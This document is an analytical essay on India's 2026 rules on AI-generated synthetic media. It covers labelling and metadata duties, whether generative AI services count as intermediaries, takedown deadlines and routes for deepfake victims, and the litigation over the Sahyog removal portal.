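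The last test excludes the most content, including cartoons and probably a synthetic picture of an empty beach, which shows neither a person nor an event. The person need not exist, so pictures of a photorealistic fashion model invented to sell clothes are SGI even though they impersonate nobody. The rule doesn't specify whose perception counts. King Stubb & Kasiva assume a reasonable person's, which seems likely, though a clip that a film editor would immediately recognise as synthetic may fool most people who see it on a phone.

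The rules make three exclusions. The first covers routine or good-faith editing, including colour adjustment, noise reduction and compression, if it does not materially change the substance, context or meaning. The second covers documents, presentations, teaching materials and research outputs, including hypothetical or illustrative content, unless the result is a false document or record. The third covers the use of computers "solely" to improve accessibility, quality, translation or the like, provided this does not generate or alter any material part of the original.

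A wedding photographer can warm the skin tones in a picture without labelling it, because technical changes that do not misrepresent anything are exempt, according to the ministry's FAQ as reported by India TV (2026). The exemption depends on the effect of the edit, not on the software used. Recolouring muddy water in a protest photograph so that it looks like blood is also a colour adjustment, but it changes the photograph's meaning.

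**A cloned voice dubbing a real speech** is a harder case. Suppose a minister speaks in Hindi and her office releases an accurate Tamil translation in a clone of her voice. The dub probably needs a label, because the exclusion for translation applies only if the computer generates no material part of the audio, and here it has generated the whole soundtrack. Subtitles would clearly fit the exclusion. Her office could reasonably argue that the material part of a speech is its meaning, which the dub preserves, but listeners would still hear her speak fluent Tamil, which she may not be able to do.

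**A labelled satirical deepfake** is still synthetically generated information (SGI). Suppose a comedian posts a realistic video of the prime minister singing a pop song, with "AI satire" written across it. The video remains SGI because, if a label could take it outside the definition, the duty to label would end as soon as someone complied. King Stubb & Kasiva point out that there is also no exemption for satire. The label does matter to whether the video is prohibited, because the rule against false depictions of real people covers only depictions that are likely to deceive.

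A false article written by a chatbot is outside the definition because it is only text. If a user posts one reporting that a named bank has collapsed, the older provisions on misinformation apply, but nobody has to label it as AI-generated. If the user adds a synthetic photograph of crowds outside the bank, only the photograph needs a label. India TV's description of the rules as requiring labels on "all AI-generated and synthetic content" is therefore too broad.

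### What the makers of tools must do

Rule 3(3) puts duties on an intermediary whose service lets users create or alter SGI. It must use "reasonable and appropriate technical measures" to stop them making content that breaks the law, including content that

- is sexual material involving children, an intimate image shared without consent, or otherwise obscene, indecent or invasive of privacy;
- creates a false document or electronic record;
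- relates to making or obtaining explosives, arms or ammunition;
- falsely depicts a real person or event in a way likely to deceive.

It is not entirely clear whether the listed items are examples of illegal content or separate prohibitions. SCC Online's summary treats them as things a tool must block even if no other law prohibits them. When the government described the duty in Parliament, it referred to content "that violates any law", which suggests they are examples. The difference matters for merely "vulgar" images and for a mining company's synthetic video on handling explosives safely. Reading the list as examples seems better, because otherwise a ministry would be banning lawful speech through a rule about intermediaries.

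A company also has to decide whether its tool will fulfil a request before it knows how anyone will use the result. The comedian's video is lawful with a clear label but may be prohibited without one, and the company cannot know whether the comedian will later crop the label off. A cautious company may refuse to depict real politicians, and the rule gives it no incentive to allow such depictions.

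All content that passes this filter must carry a label that viewers can easily notice or, for audio, a spoken disclosure at the start. Where technically feasible, the tool must also embed permanent metadata or another record of origin, with a unique identifier for the service that made the content. The intermediary may not let users remove the label or the metadata. It must also warn users that misuse can lead to punishment under laws on crime, elections and the protection of women and children.

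The rules in force require a label to have "prominent visibility in the visual display" but set no percentage, according to the wording quoted in ThePrint's *Govt pitches continuous on-screen label for AI-generated content, extends public feedback deadline* (2026). The draft required a visual label to fill a tenth of the surface, and King Stubb & Kasiva's guide still gives this as the rule, with "10%" printed on its cover. A company that follows the guide will probably comply, but with a much larger label than the law requires.

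That wording doesn't mention duration either. On 21 April 2026 MeitY proposed to require "continuous and clearly visible display of such label throughout the duration of the content", and gave the public until 7 May to comment. A notice shown only in the opening seconds of a video, which is arguably enough today, would then fail. The change has a good reason, since anyone can cut an excerpt from the middle of a film and leave the notice behind. But it would be a nuisance for a feature film with a few minutes of synthetic crowds, unless the ministry treats "the content" as only those minutes. The proposal appears to have still been pending in late August 2026, when Hindustan Times reported that the ministry might bring the rule on advisories into force separately. The *Corrigenda* (2026), MeitY's 26 February correction to the February rules, fixed references to the criminal codes and did not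 change the labelling text.

### What large platforms must do

A deepfake's maker may have used a foreign tool that does not comply with Indian law, so Rule 4(1A) adds a second check on the platforms where people see the content. Before a significant social media intermediary publishes an upload, it must ask the user whether the content is SGI and use technical measures to verify the answer. These measures may vary with the "nature/format/source" of the content, according to Vikaspedia, an Indian public-information portal. If either the user or the check identifies the content as SGI, the platform must display a label.

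Suppose a user uploads a synthetic video of a bank robbery and declares it genuine. If the platform's detector identifies the video as synthetic and the platform labels it, the platform has complied. If the detector misses it, two parts of the rule conflict over whether the platform has complied. One requires only reasonable and proportionate steps to check declarations, which the platform took. The other makes the platform responsible for ensuring that no SGI is published without a declaration or label, and this video was published without either. A court would probably follow the first, because the Rules deem a platform to have failed in due diligence when it "knowingly permitted, promoted, or failed to act upon" offending content. Freshfields, another law firm, lists the scope of "reasonable and appropriate technical measures" among the open questions. Until a court settles it, platforms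 have a reason to label too much, because the Rules don't penalise mistaken labels.

The distinction between tools and platforms is also not always clear. The government told Parliament in July 2026 that intermediaries must deploy measures against users "disseminating" unlawful SGI as well as creating it. A video app with built-in AI effects has both sets of duties, and a smaller sharing site without such effects may still have some of the duties in Rule 3(3).

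### Whether a generative AI service is an intermediary

All these duties fall on intermediaries, which handle records on someone else's behalf. It is far from clear that a company does this when its model generates a new picture or answer.

Rajkotwala and Ghopesh (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence under India's IT Rules*, argue that the definition of an intermediary concerns what a service does with existing records. Some AI services fit this, but a chatbot's answer does not exist until the chatbot produces it. Section 79 supports the same reading because it protects a service only against liability for third-party information. If the chatbot's words are the company's own, the company has no safe harbour to lose for them.

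The Calcutta High Court leaned towards this view in a 2026 suit by IndiaMart, an online business marketplace, against OpenAI. It said ChatGPT was probably an "originator", the Act's term for someone who sends or generates a message. According to JSA (2026), the court contrasted ChatGPT with search engines, which work like directories and show users results from other websites. However, Justice Kapur called the question "complicated and vexed" and left it for a full trial with expert evidence, according to Prime Legal's *Denying Safe Harbor*.

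The opposing argument is that someone who uploads a photograph and tells an app to put a friend's face on an actor's body has chosen the people, the scene and the purpose. The app has provided a service with respect to the user's record, as a photo lab does when it retouches a print, and this fits the Act's definition of an intermediary. The Act's definition of an originator also includes a person who causes a message to be generated, which could be the user. This argument works well for editing tools, but it is much weaker for a chatbot that invents a criminal conviction when asked an open question about a local doctor, because the user wanted information and did not ask for that claim.

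The Rules cannot settle the matter by assuming that AI tools are intermediaries, because a ministry's rule can't enlarge a definition in the Act.

On 29 July 2026 an MP asked the government whether chatbots and other generative systems are intermediaries, and whether it would issue guidelines distinguishing services that lead users to other people's content from those that generate their own. ANI's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026) reports that Jitin Prasada, the junior minister for information technology, replied in writing that a service's status depends on "the nature of the service provided, the functions performed" and the applicable law. He announced no such guidelines. His answer fits the Act's record-by-record definition, but it doesn't let a developer know in advance whether its product is an intermediary. In the same month Outlook Business reported that officials were examining whether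 AI companies should have safe harbour at all.

Each of these answers has a drawback. If a generative service is the author of its output, Rule 3(3) does not apply to it. A person it defames can sue it as the author, which is a real deterrent, but no one can use the IT Rules to make it label a harmless synthetic video. If the service merely acts for its users, it must filter, label and embed metadata, but it can claim protection from liability for what those users make. The victim of a deepfake may then have a weaker case against the company whose tool produced it. To get that protection, the company would still have to satisfy a court that its service did not "select or modify" the information, which would be difficult for an image generator.

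The government's answer, applied service by service, produces a better result than either extreme. Chatbots that write text are the most likely to count as authors, but text needs no label anyway. Face-swapping and voice-cloning apps have the best claim to be acting for their users, and these are the tools the rule most needs to reach. The hardest cases are services that turn a one-line prompt into a minute of realistic video, because the user supplies the idea and the model nearly everything else. A company offering such a service would be sensible to add labels however its lawyers read the definition, since labelling costs far less than a lawsuit about its status.

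None of the answers applies to a person who downloads a model and runs it on a home computer. No intermediary is involved in generating the output, so none has to filter or label it at that stage. The only remaining check is at upload.

### How far labels and detection can work

That check depends on software that can recognise synthetic content, and even a good detector makes many mistakes across a very large number of files. Suppose users upload a million videos in a day and declare them all genuine, but 50,000 are synthetic. A detector that catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 2% of the real videos will label 45,000 fakes, miss 5,000 and label 19,000 genuine videos as synthetic. Nearly three in ten of its labels will be wrong. These figures are invented, and real platforms may do better or worse. One of the 19,000 genuine videos might be a bystander's recording of police violence,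 and the officers could cite the label to dismiss it as fake.

Metadata avoids this problem because the tool records what it made, so nobody has to guess. But King Stubb & Kasiva note that screenshots, re-encoding and compression can strip it out, and a commentary on Mondaq expresses doubt that anyone can make a truly indelible watermark in an open digital environment. Rule 3(3) forbids intermediaries from helping users remove the marks, but users can take a screenshot without that help. The commentary recommends aligning India's requirement with C2PA, a standard that Adobe and Microsoft have committed to using. A shared standard would let a platform read marks made by another company's tool, but a file stripped of its metadata would still look like any other unmarked file.

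Incomplete labelling may also mislead people, because once viewers expect synthetic videos to carry a label, a forged video without one looks more trustworthy. Honest advertisers will label their content, but fraudsters will crop the label off or use a tool that doesn't add one.

NDTV describes the main purpose of the metadata as traceability. When someone uses a deepfake for fraud, investigators can see which tool produced it, so the government's case does not depend on labels stopping fraudsters. The rule requires the metadata to identify only the service, though NDTV says the file would also record who made it. Police could then ask the service for its account records, and many offenders are careless. The government is also building detectors, which would help investigators with files that have lost their metadata. IANS's *India Tightens Deepfake Rules* (2026) names two, Saakshya and AI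 Vishleshak.

There is still little public evidence on how well these measures work in India. From what is known so far, the metadata duty looks easier to defend than the duty to verify uploads. Metadata costs little to add, rarely marks a genuine video as fake, and is useful even if only some files keep it. The verification duty makes platforms responsible for a technical judgement that they will often get wrong, both by missing synthetic uploads and by flagging genuine ones.

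Labels do little to help some of the people deepfakes hurt most. According to King Stubb & Kasiva, about a tenth of complaints to a national helpline run by Rati, an Indian organisation, now involve deepfakes or AI-manipulated sexual images, and many of the women affected withdraw from online spaces. A woman whose face is put into a pornographic video is humiliated even if every viewer knows it is fake. She needs the tool to block the video from being made or, once it exists, the platform to remove it quickly.

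## Removing a deepfake: who can order it, and how fast

Under Indian law, the person shown in a deepfake, officials and courts can all demand that a platform remove it. Officials can demand the removal of any unlawful post, so the main court cases about this power concern free speech in general and only occasionally deepfakes.

### Notices from officials

Rule 3(1)(d) defines what gives a platform "actual knowledge" under Section 79. Until 15 November 2025, a notification from an authorised government agency was enough, and the rule set no minimum rank for the sender and did not specify what reasons to give. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology then replaced the clause, and actual knowledge now arises only from a court order or a "reasoned intimation", a written notice by an authorised officer.

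The officer must hold at least the rank of joint secretary, a senior civil service post, in the central or a state government. A director can act where there is no joint secretary. In the police, only a specially authorised officer of at least Deputy Inspector General rank can send a notice. The notice must give the legal provision it relies on, the nature of the unlawful act, and the exact web address or other location of the content. An officer therefore can't tell a platform to remove "all deepfakes of the chief minister" without listing where each one is.

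Once a month an officer at the rank of secretary, who usually heads a department, must review the notices and check that they are necessary, proportionate and consistent with Section 79(3)(b). Natural justice normally means hearing the person affected, and the rule doesn't require anyone even to tell the user. The Press Information Bureau's *Government notifies amendments to Rule 3(1)(d) of the IT Rules, 2021* (2025) therefore overstates the protection when it says the changes "uphold the principles of natural justice". The reviewer works for the same government that sent the notice and may not see it for weeks. If the reviewer finds that a notice was wrong, the rule doesn't require anyone to restore the post.

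The grounds for removal are also broad. The rule lists those in Article 19(2) of the Constitution, such as public order and defamation, then adds "any information which is prohibited under any law". *Shreya Singhal* limited government notifications to the Article 19(2) grounds, so an intimation that relies only on the added phrase is open to challenge.

The limits on rank have some effect when a user can get to court. In August 2026 a police superintendent in Haryana had Facebook block a local news company's page, saying that one of the company's directors was using it to intimidate the victim in an extortion case. On 5 October the Punjab and Haryana High Court set the notice aside because a superintendent ranks below a Deputy Inspector General. Bar & Bench's *Social media users must be given copy of takedown order* reports that Justice Tribhuvan Dahiya also read into the Rules a new duty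 for the authorities to send the user a copy of the intimation when they send it to the platform.

Other officers may be ignoring the rank limit. *'Bid to eliminate the messenger'*, Singh's August 2026 article in The News Minute, quotes freelance journalist Sachin Gupta, who received two police notices through X. Gupta said that inspectors, several ranks too junior, had sent both and that senior officers in the two districts knew nothing about them. A platform could refuse such a notice because it does not create actual knowledge under the rule, but the platform now has very little time to check who signed it.

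### The deadlines since February 2026

The Gazette of India (2026) published shorter deadlines on 10 February, and they took effect on 20 February. *India tightens AI rules for social media platforms* (Hairsine, 2026) reported the three-hour limit the day after the government issued it. The deadlines had been binding on platforms for six months when some news reports in August 2026 described them as proposals.

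Platforms now have three hours to comply with a court order or government notice, and two hours to act on a complaint about an intimate image or an impersonation. They have 36 hours, down from 72, to act on most other requests to remove prohibited content, according to MeitY's *IT Act & Rules*, and seven days, down from 15, to resolve ordinary complaints.

A commentary published by Chambers, a legal publisher, questions the three-hour limit on grounds of due process, free expression and feasibility. Vision IAS, which trains civil service candidates, says it is difficult to decide within two or three hours whether a post is lawful. It expects platforms to rely on automated systems, which may remove satire and news by mistake.

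This criticism applies differently to the two deadlines. Under the three-hour rule, the officer or judge has already decided that the content is unlawful, and the platform only has to find and remove it. But the platform loses the chance to check the notice, ask a question or go to court before complying. The rule applies to every intermediary, including a small forum run by two people, which cannot staff a desk around the clock as a large company can.

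Under the two-hour rule, the platform must judge complaints for itself. Nudity is usually easy to judge because a moderator can see it in the file, but impersonation is harder. For example, a politician's aide might complain that a comedian's labelled video of the politician singing is an "artificially morphed" image. The moderator then has two hours to decide whether the video is impersonation or a joke. Removing it carries almost no legal risk, but the company may lose its safe harbour if it leaves the video up. A two-hour limit for intimate images and a longer one for other impersonation would have addressed most of this objection.

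### An intimate deepfake of a private person

For someone whose face appears in a pornographic deepfake on a social network, the fastest route to removal is a complaint to the platform under Rule 3(2)(b), which requires neither a police report nor a lawyer.

| Route | Who decides | Time the platform has | What comes before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint to the platform | The platform | Two hours | Nothing, once she finds the form |
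| Police or cybercrime portal, then an intimation | A senior officer | Three hours | As long as the police take |
| Court order | A judge | Three hours | Filing a case and getting a hearing |
| Grievance Appellate Committee | A government-appointed panel | Whatever the panel orders | A refusal or silence from the platform, then up to about 30 days |

If the first route works, the platform removes the video by eleven. The other deadlines start only when the platform receives an order, and the Rules do not limit how long an officer or judge may take to issue one. She is unlikely to get a Section 69A order, because it requires grounds such as state security or public order, and one forged video of a teacher rarely threatens either.

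MeitY's *Standard Operating Procedure to curtail dissemination of Non-Consensual Intimate Imagery (NCII) content* (2026) explains these options to victims. MeitY wrote it after the Madras High Court, hearing a woman's petition in July 2025, asked for a model of what "a victim girl must do". A victim can have someone else complain on her behalf. She can also report the video on the national cybercrime portal or by calling 1930, or go to a One Stop Centre, a government office that helps women with complaints and offers counselling and legal aid.

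The document gives an outdated deadline for platforms to act on a complaint, the detail that matters most to the victim. It allows them 24 hours, but MeitY cut the limit to two hours on 10 February 2026, the same day it sent the document to ministries and states and asked them to translate and publicise it. A victim who follows this official guide may wait a day before she realises that the platform has broken the rule.

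Removing one copy of a video rarely gets it off the internet for good. Under the procedure, large platforms are to compute a hash of the video and search for other uploads that match it. Platforms that have joined Sahyog, the Home Ministry's portal for removal notices, also send the hash to a central bank so that the video can be detected if it resurfaces elsewhere. Search engines should drop links to the video from their results. Domain registrars and content delivery networks, which store copies of websites close to their visitors, have 24 hours to make the video inaccessible.

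These are sensible steps, and probably worth more to her than the cut from 24 hours to two. But the document includes a disclaimer that it is not part of the Rules, and the rule it cites for hash matching only asks platforms to "endeavour" to use such tools. None of these steps works on copies forwarded on an encrypted messaging service, because the company cannot see the files.

### *X Corp v Union of India*

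A cybercrime centre in the Home Ministry runs the Sahyog portal (Hindustan Times, *The government's two routes to getting social media posts taken down, explained*, 2026). Authorised agencies use it to send removal notices and requests for user data. Many large platforms told the Delhi High Court, which was examining the portal in *Shabana v Govt. of NCT of Delhi*, that they were willing to join. X refused and asked the Karnataka High Court to declare the system unlawful.

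X argued that Section 79(3)(b) only states when a platform loses an immunity, so it gives no official the power to order anything removed. Parliament had created such a power in Section 69A, with narrow grounds, written reasons and a committee. X said officials across the country were using Sahyog notices to block content without those safeguards and deciding for themselves what was "unlawful". It also asked the court to protect its staff from coercion over its refusal to join Sahyog.

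The government replied that the internet had changed greatly since *Shreya Singhal*, that its officers could target only content that existing laws prohibited, and that a foreign company could not claim the free-speech rights that Article 19 gives to citizens. X then relied on Article 14, the equality guarantee, which protects everyone against arbitrary state action. Parties that joined the case on X's side added that the removals affected Indian users, who do have rights under Article 19.

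On 24 September 2025 Justice M. Nagaprasanna dismissed the petition. *Due Diligence over Due Process?*, by Anand, Bhatnagar and Dubey, sets out his main findings. He held that Section 69A and Rule 3(1)(d) can coexist, because Section 69A governs blocking orders while Rule 3(1)(d) sets a condition for keeping safe harbour. He found that the term "unlawful information" was not vague, because other laws define what is unlawful. In his view Sahyog, which he called an "instrument for public good", created no new power and only carried messages between officials and companies. He also held that X could not rely on Article 19, either directly or through Article 14.

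The judge said that the Supreme Court had been considering the 2011 Rules in *Shreya Singhal*, and that the 2021 Rules impose much broader duties and may need a fresh interpretation. This is the weakest part of the ruling, because the Supreme Court also narrowed Section 79(3)(b) itself. Parliament has not changed that subsection since, and a ministry can't undo the Court's reading of a statute by writing new rules under it.

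That doesn't mean X should have won on everything. *Shreya Singhal* accepted a government notification as one of two ways a platform can gain actual knowledge, so the Supreme Court evidently expected officials to send some notices outside Section 69A. But X is right that Section 79(3)(b) gives officials no power to order removal, so an intimation is a warning. A platform that thinks the intimation is mistaken may leave the post up and defend itself if sued or prosecuted. Officials know, however, that hardly any company will take that risk over a stranger's post.

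The lawyers Anand and colleagues criticise the judgment mostly for what it left out. In their view, it leaves India with two removal systems, and officials have an incentive to prefer the one with fewer safeguards. The court didn't address the possibility that users may never learn why a post was removed. They also expect the government to cite the ruling whenever a platform tries to defend its users' rights in court.

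One can overstate the contrast between Section 69A and Rule 3(1)(d). The Leaflet's *An exhaustive takedown of Karnataka HC's decision upholding Sahyog portal* describes the committee that reviews Section 69A orders as "judicial", but its members are government officials. A month after the judgment, MeitY also added requirements on rank, reasons and review to Rule 3(1)(d), which answered part of X's complaint. The main remaining differences are that Rule 3(1)(d) has wider grounds and involves no attempt to hear the user.

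The judge also said that X complies with comparable removal laws in the United States. The closest American example is the Take It Down Act of 2025, which gives platforms 48 hours to remove intimate images, including deepfakes, after the person shown requests it. X objected to officials removing anything they consider unlawful, but nobody in the case objected to a rule like the American one.

X and the DigiPub News India Foundation, an association of online publishers, appealed to a larger bench of the same court. In February 2026 the comedian Kunal Kamra, who had won a challenge to the fact check unit, and the senior advocate Haresh Jagtiani filed petitions in the Bombay High Court against Sahyog and the amended Rule 3(1)(d). As Indian citizens they can rely on Article 19, so the government's argument about foreign companies would not apply to them.

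The Bombay High Court had not ruled on the petitions when the government asked the Supreme Court to take over all four cases. On 22 July 2026 the Supreme Court suspended the cases while it considers the request, according to Bar & Bench's *Supreme Court stays High Court cases involving challenge to Centre's Sahyog portal*. On 11 September the Bombay High Court adjourned its two petitions without setting a new date, according to Free Press Journal's *Bombay HC Adjourns Kunal Kamra’s Plea Against Sahyog Portal Sine Die*. The judgment of September 2025 therefore remains in force, and officials can keep sending notices.

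Anand and colleagues found no duty for platforms to join Sahyog in the Karnataka judgment or in the Delhi orders up to that time. In a public interest case about deepfakes, the Gujarat High Court later directed X to join Sahyog, and on 14 August 2026 X asked the court to modify the direction, according to LiveLaw's *X Moves Gujarat High Court Seeking Modification Of Direction* (2026).

### What courts order themselves

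Two petitions in the Delhi High Court asked judges to make the government act on deepfakes generally. Chaitanya Rohilla, a lawyer, filed one in 2023, and Rajat Sharma, a television journalist, filed the other in 2024. In November 2024 the government told the court it had set up a committee on the subject. The judges told the committee to hear from platforms and victims, look at foreign laws and report within three months.

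The committee's status report of March 2025 noted that deepfakes had no agreed definition. People the committee had consulted wanted mandatory disclosure and labelling, better complaint systems, and a focus on malicious users over creative ones. The report put more weight on improving investigation and enforcement than on new legislation. Labelling entered the Rules eleven months later. But the committee had no power to remove videos, and the petitions gave no quick remedy to people already shown in deepfakes online.

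Celebrities have had more success with injunctions. India has no statute on personality rights, the rights to control the use of one's name, face and voice. Judges have derived these rights from privacy, trademark law and the tort of passing off, which stops traders from misrepresenting their goods as someone else's. In September 2023 the Delhi High Court barred a group of named defendants, and anyone else, from exploiting the actor Anil Kapoor's name, image, voice and catchphrase, including through AI and face morphing.

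In July 2024 the Bombay High Court restrained companies whose software let users turn any recording into an imitation of the singer Arijit Singh's voice. The judge held that offering such a tool without Singh's permission itself violated his rights. The order applied to the makers of the tools, whom a removal notice to a social network does not affect. The court did not decide whether those makers were intermediaries.

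Many more court orders followed. In September 2025, the actors Aishwarya Rai Bachchan and Abhishek Bachchan obtained orders in Delhi, and the singer Asha Bhosle obtained one in Bombay over voice cloning. In January 2026, the Madras High Court protected the actor Kamal Haasan against commercial use of his image but allowed satire and caricature, an exception that the IT Rules lack.

These orders usually name "John Doe", a stand-in for unidentified defendants, so they formally bind every anonymous uploader. But a court can punish someone for contempt only if it can identify them and they knew of the order, and an uploader abroad has little to fear. Platforms carry out most of the enforcement. Courts order them to remove listed links and hand over account details, and often let the celebrity report new links later without filing another case. A copy posted at a new address still stays up until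 someone finds it.

The schoolteacher could hardly use this remedy. The Delhi High Court hears ordinary civil suits only when the claim is worth more than 20 million rupees. She could not show a loss that large, as a film star can from lost endorsements. She could sue in a lower court, or petition a High Court for breach of her right to privacy, as the woman in the Madras case did, but that woman was a lawyer. The cost of hiring a lawyer and the prospect of describing the video in court would deter most people.

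In December 2025 the Delhi High Court began directing celebrities to the ordinary complaint procedure. It told platforms to treat suits by the actors Salman Khan and N.T. Rama Rao Jr as complaints under the IT Rules and to act on them within three days. Since February 2026, platforms have had two hours to act on a complaint about a morphed image, and the person complaining does not need to sue. If platforms met that deadline, a film star would have much less reason to go to court over a single video, and a schoolteacher could get one removed just as quickly for free.

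### How much is removed, and what

In the first half of 2025, X received 29,118 requests from the Indian government to remove content, and it says it complied with about nine in ten. According to Surya and Usmani's *Blocked, never told why*, Meta restricted 28,000 items in India in the first half of 2025, 41,400 in the second half, and 5.44 million in the first half of 2026. Only Indonesia had more, with 20.6 million.

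The two companies' figures aren't comparable, because X counts requests and Meta counts items. One request may cover a single post or thousands of copies of a fraudulent advertisement. Neither company counts deepfakes separately. X's figure also predates the three-hour deadline, so it can't show the deadline's effect.

More notices, or notices covering many more items, seem likelier causes of Meta's increase in removals than the deadline, which began seven weeks into the period. A deadline mainly changes how quickly a company acts. It might also lead the company to contest fewer notices, but that could not multiply removals by more than a hundred unless Meta had been refusing nearly all notices before. Surya and Usmani also report that restrictions seemed to grow substantially after large youth protests in May 2026.

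The government says most removals in the last two years concerned financial fraud, child sexual abuse material and offences against women and children. SFLC.in found that most of the content removed after the May protests was political. It also counted 24 blocking orders connected with one bill on redrawing parliamentary constituencies.

Both accounts could be true. Fraudsters don't complain to a digital-rights group when their advertisements are removed, so any collection of known cases will over-represent journalists and politicians. Even if only a few hundred of the 5.44 million items were political posts, their removal could still matter a great deal to public debate. Only the government can establish the proportions, and it has not published the notices. Surya and Usmani report that a request under India's freedom of information law about notices sent through Sahyog went unanswered.

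It is not always clear which ministry is responsible. In late October a senior official said MeitY was not issuing takedown orders, according to Hindustan Times' *Takedown orders not issued by Meity* (2026). About a month later X told the film critic Prashanth Rangaswamy that it had restricted his satirical post at MeitY's request. MeitY handles blocking under Section 69A, so the official may have meant only Section 79 notices, which mostly come from the police and other ministries. Raman Kumar, an Instagram user whose video on quotas for women from disadvantaged castes and tribes disappeared, did not learn who had asked for its removal.

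In an advisory reported on 2 December, MeitY asked platforms to share government notices with the users affected and to explain what action they had taken and what violation the government alleged. This would help someone like Kumar, who cannot challenge a notice he has never seen. It partly meets the Punjab and Haryana ruling, though that court placed the duty on the authorities and MeitY has passed it to the companies. As an advisory, it probably does not bind them. Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026) adds that the advisory leaves out Section 69A orders, and the rules on those orders require officials to keep requests and complaints strictly confidential.
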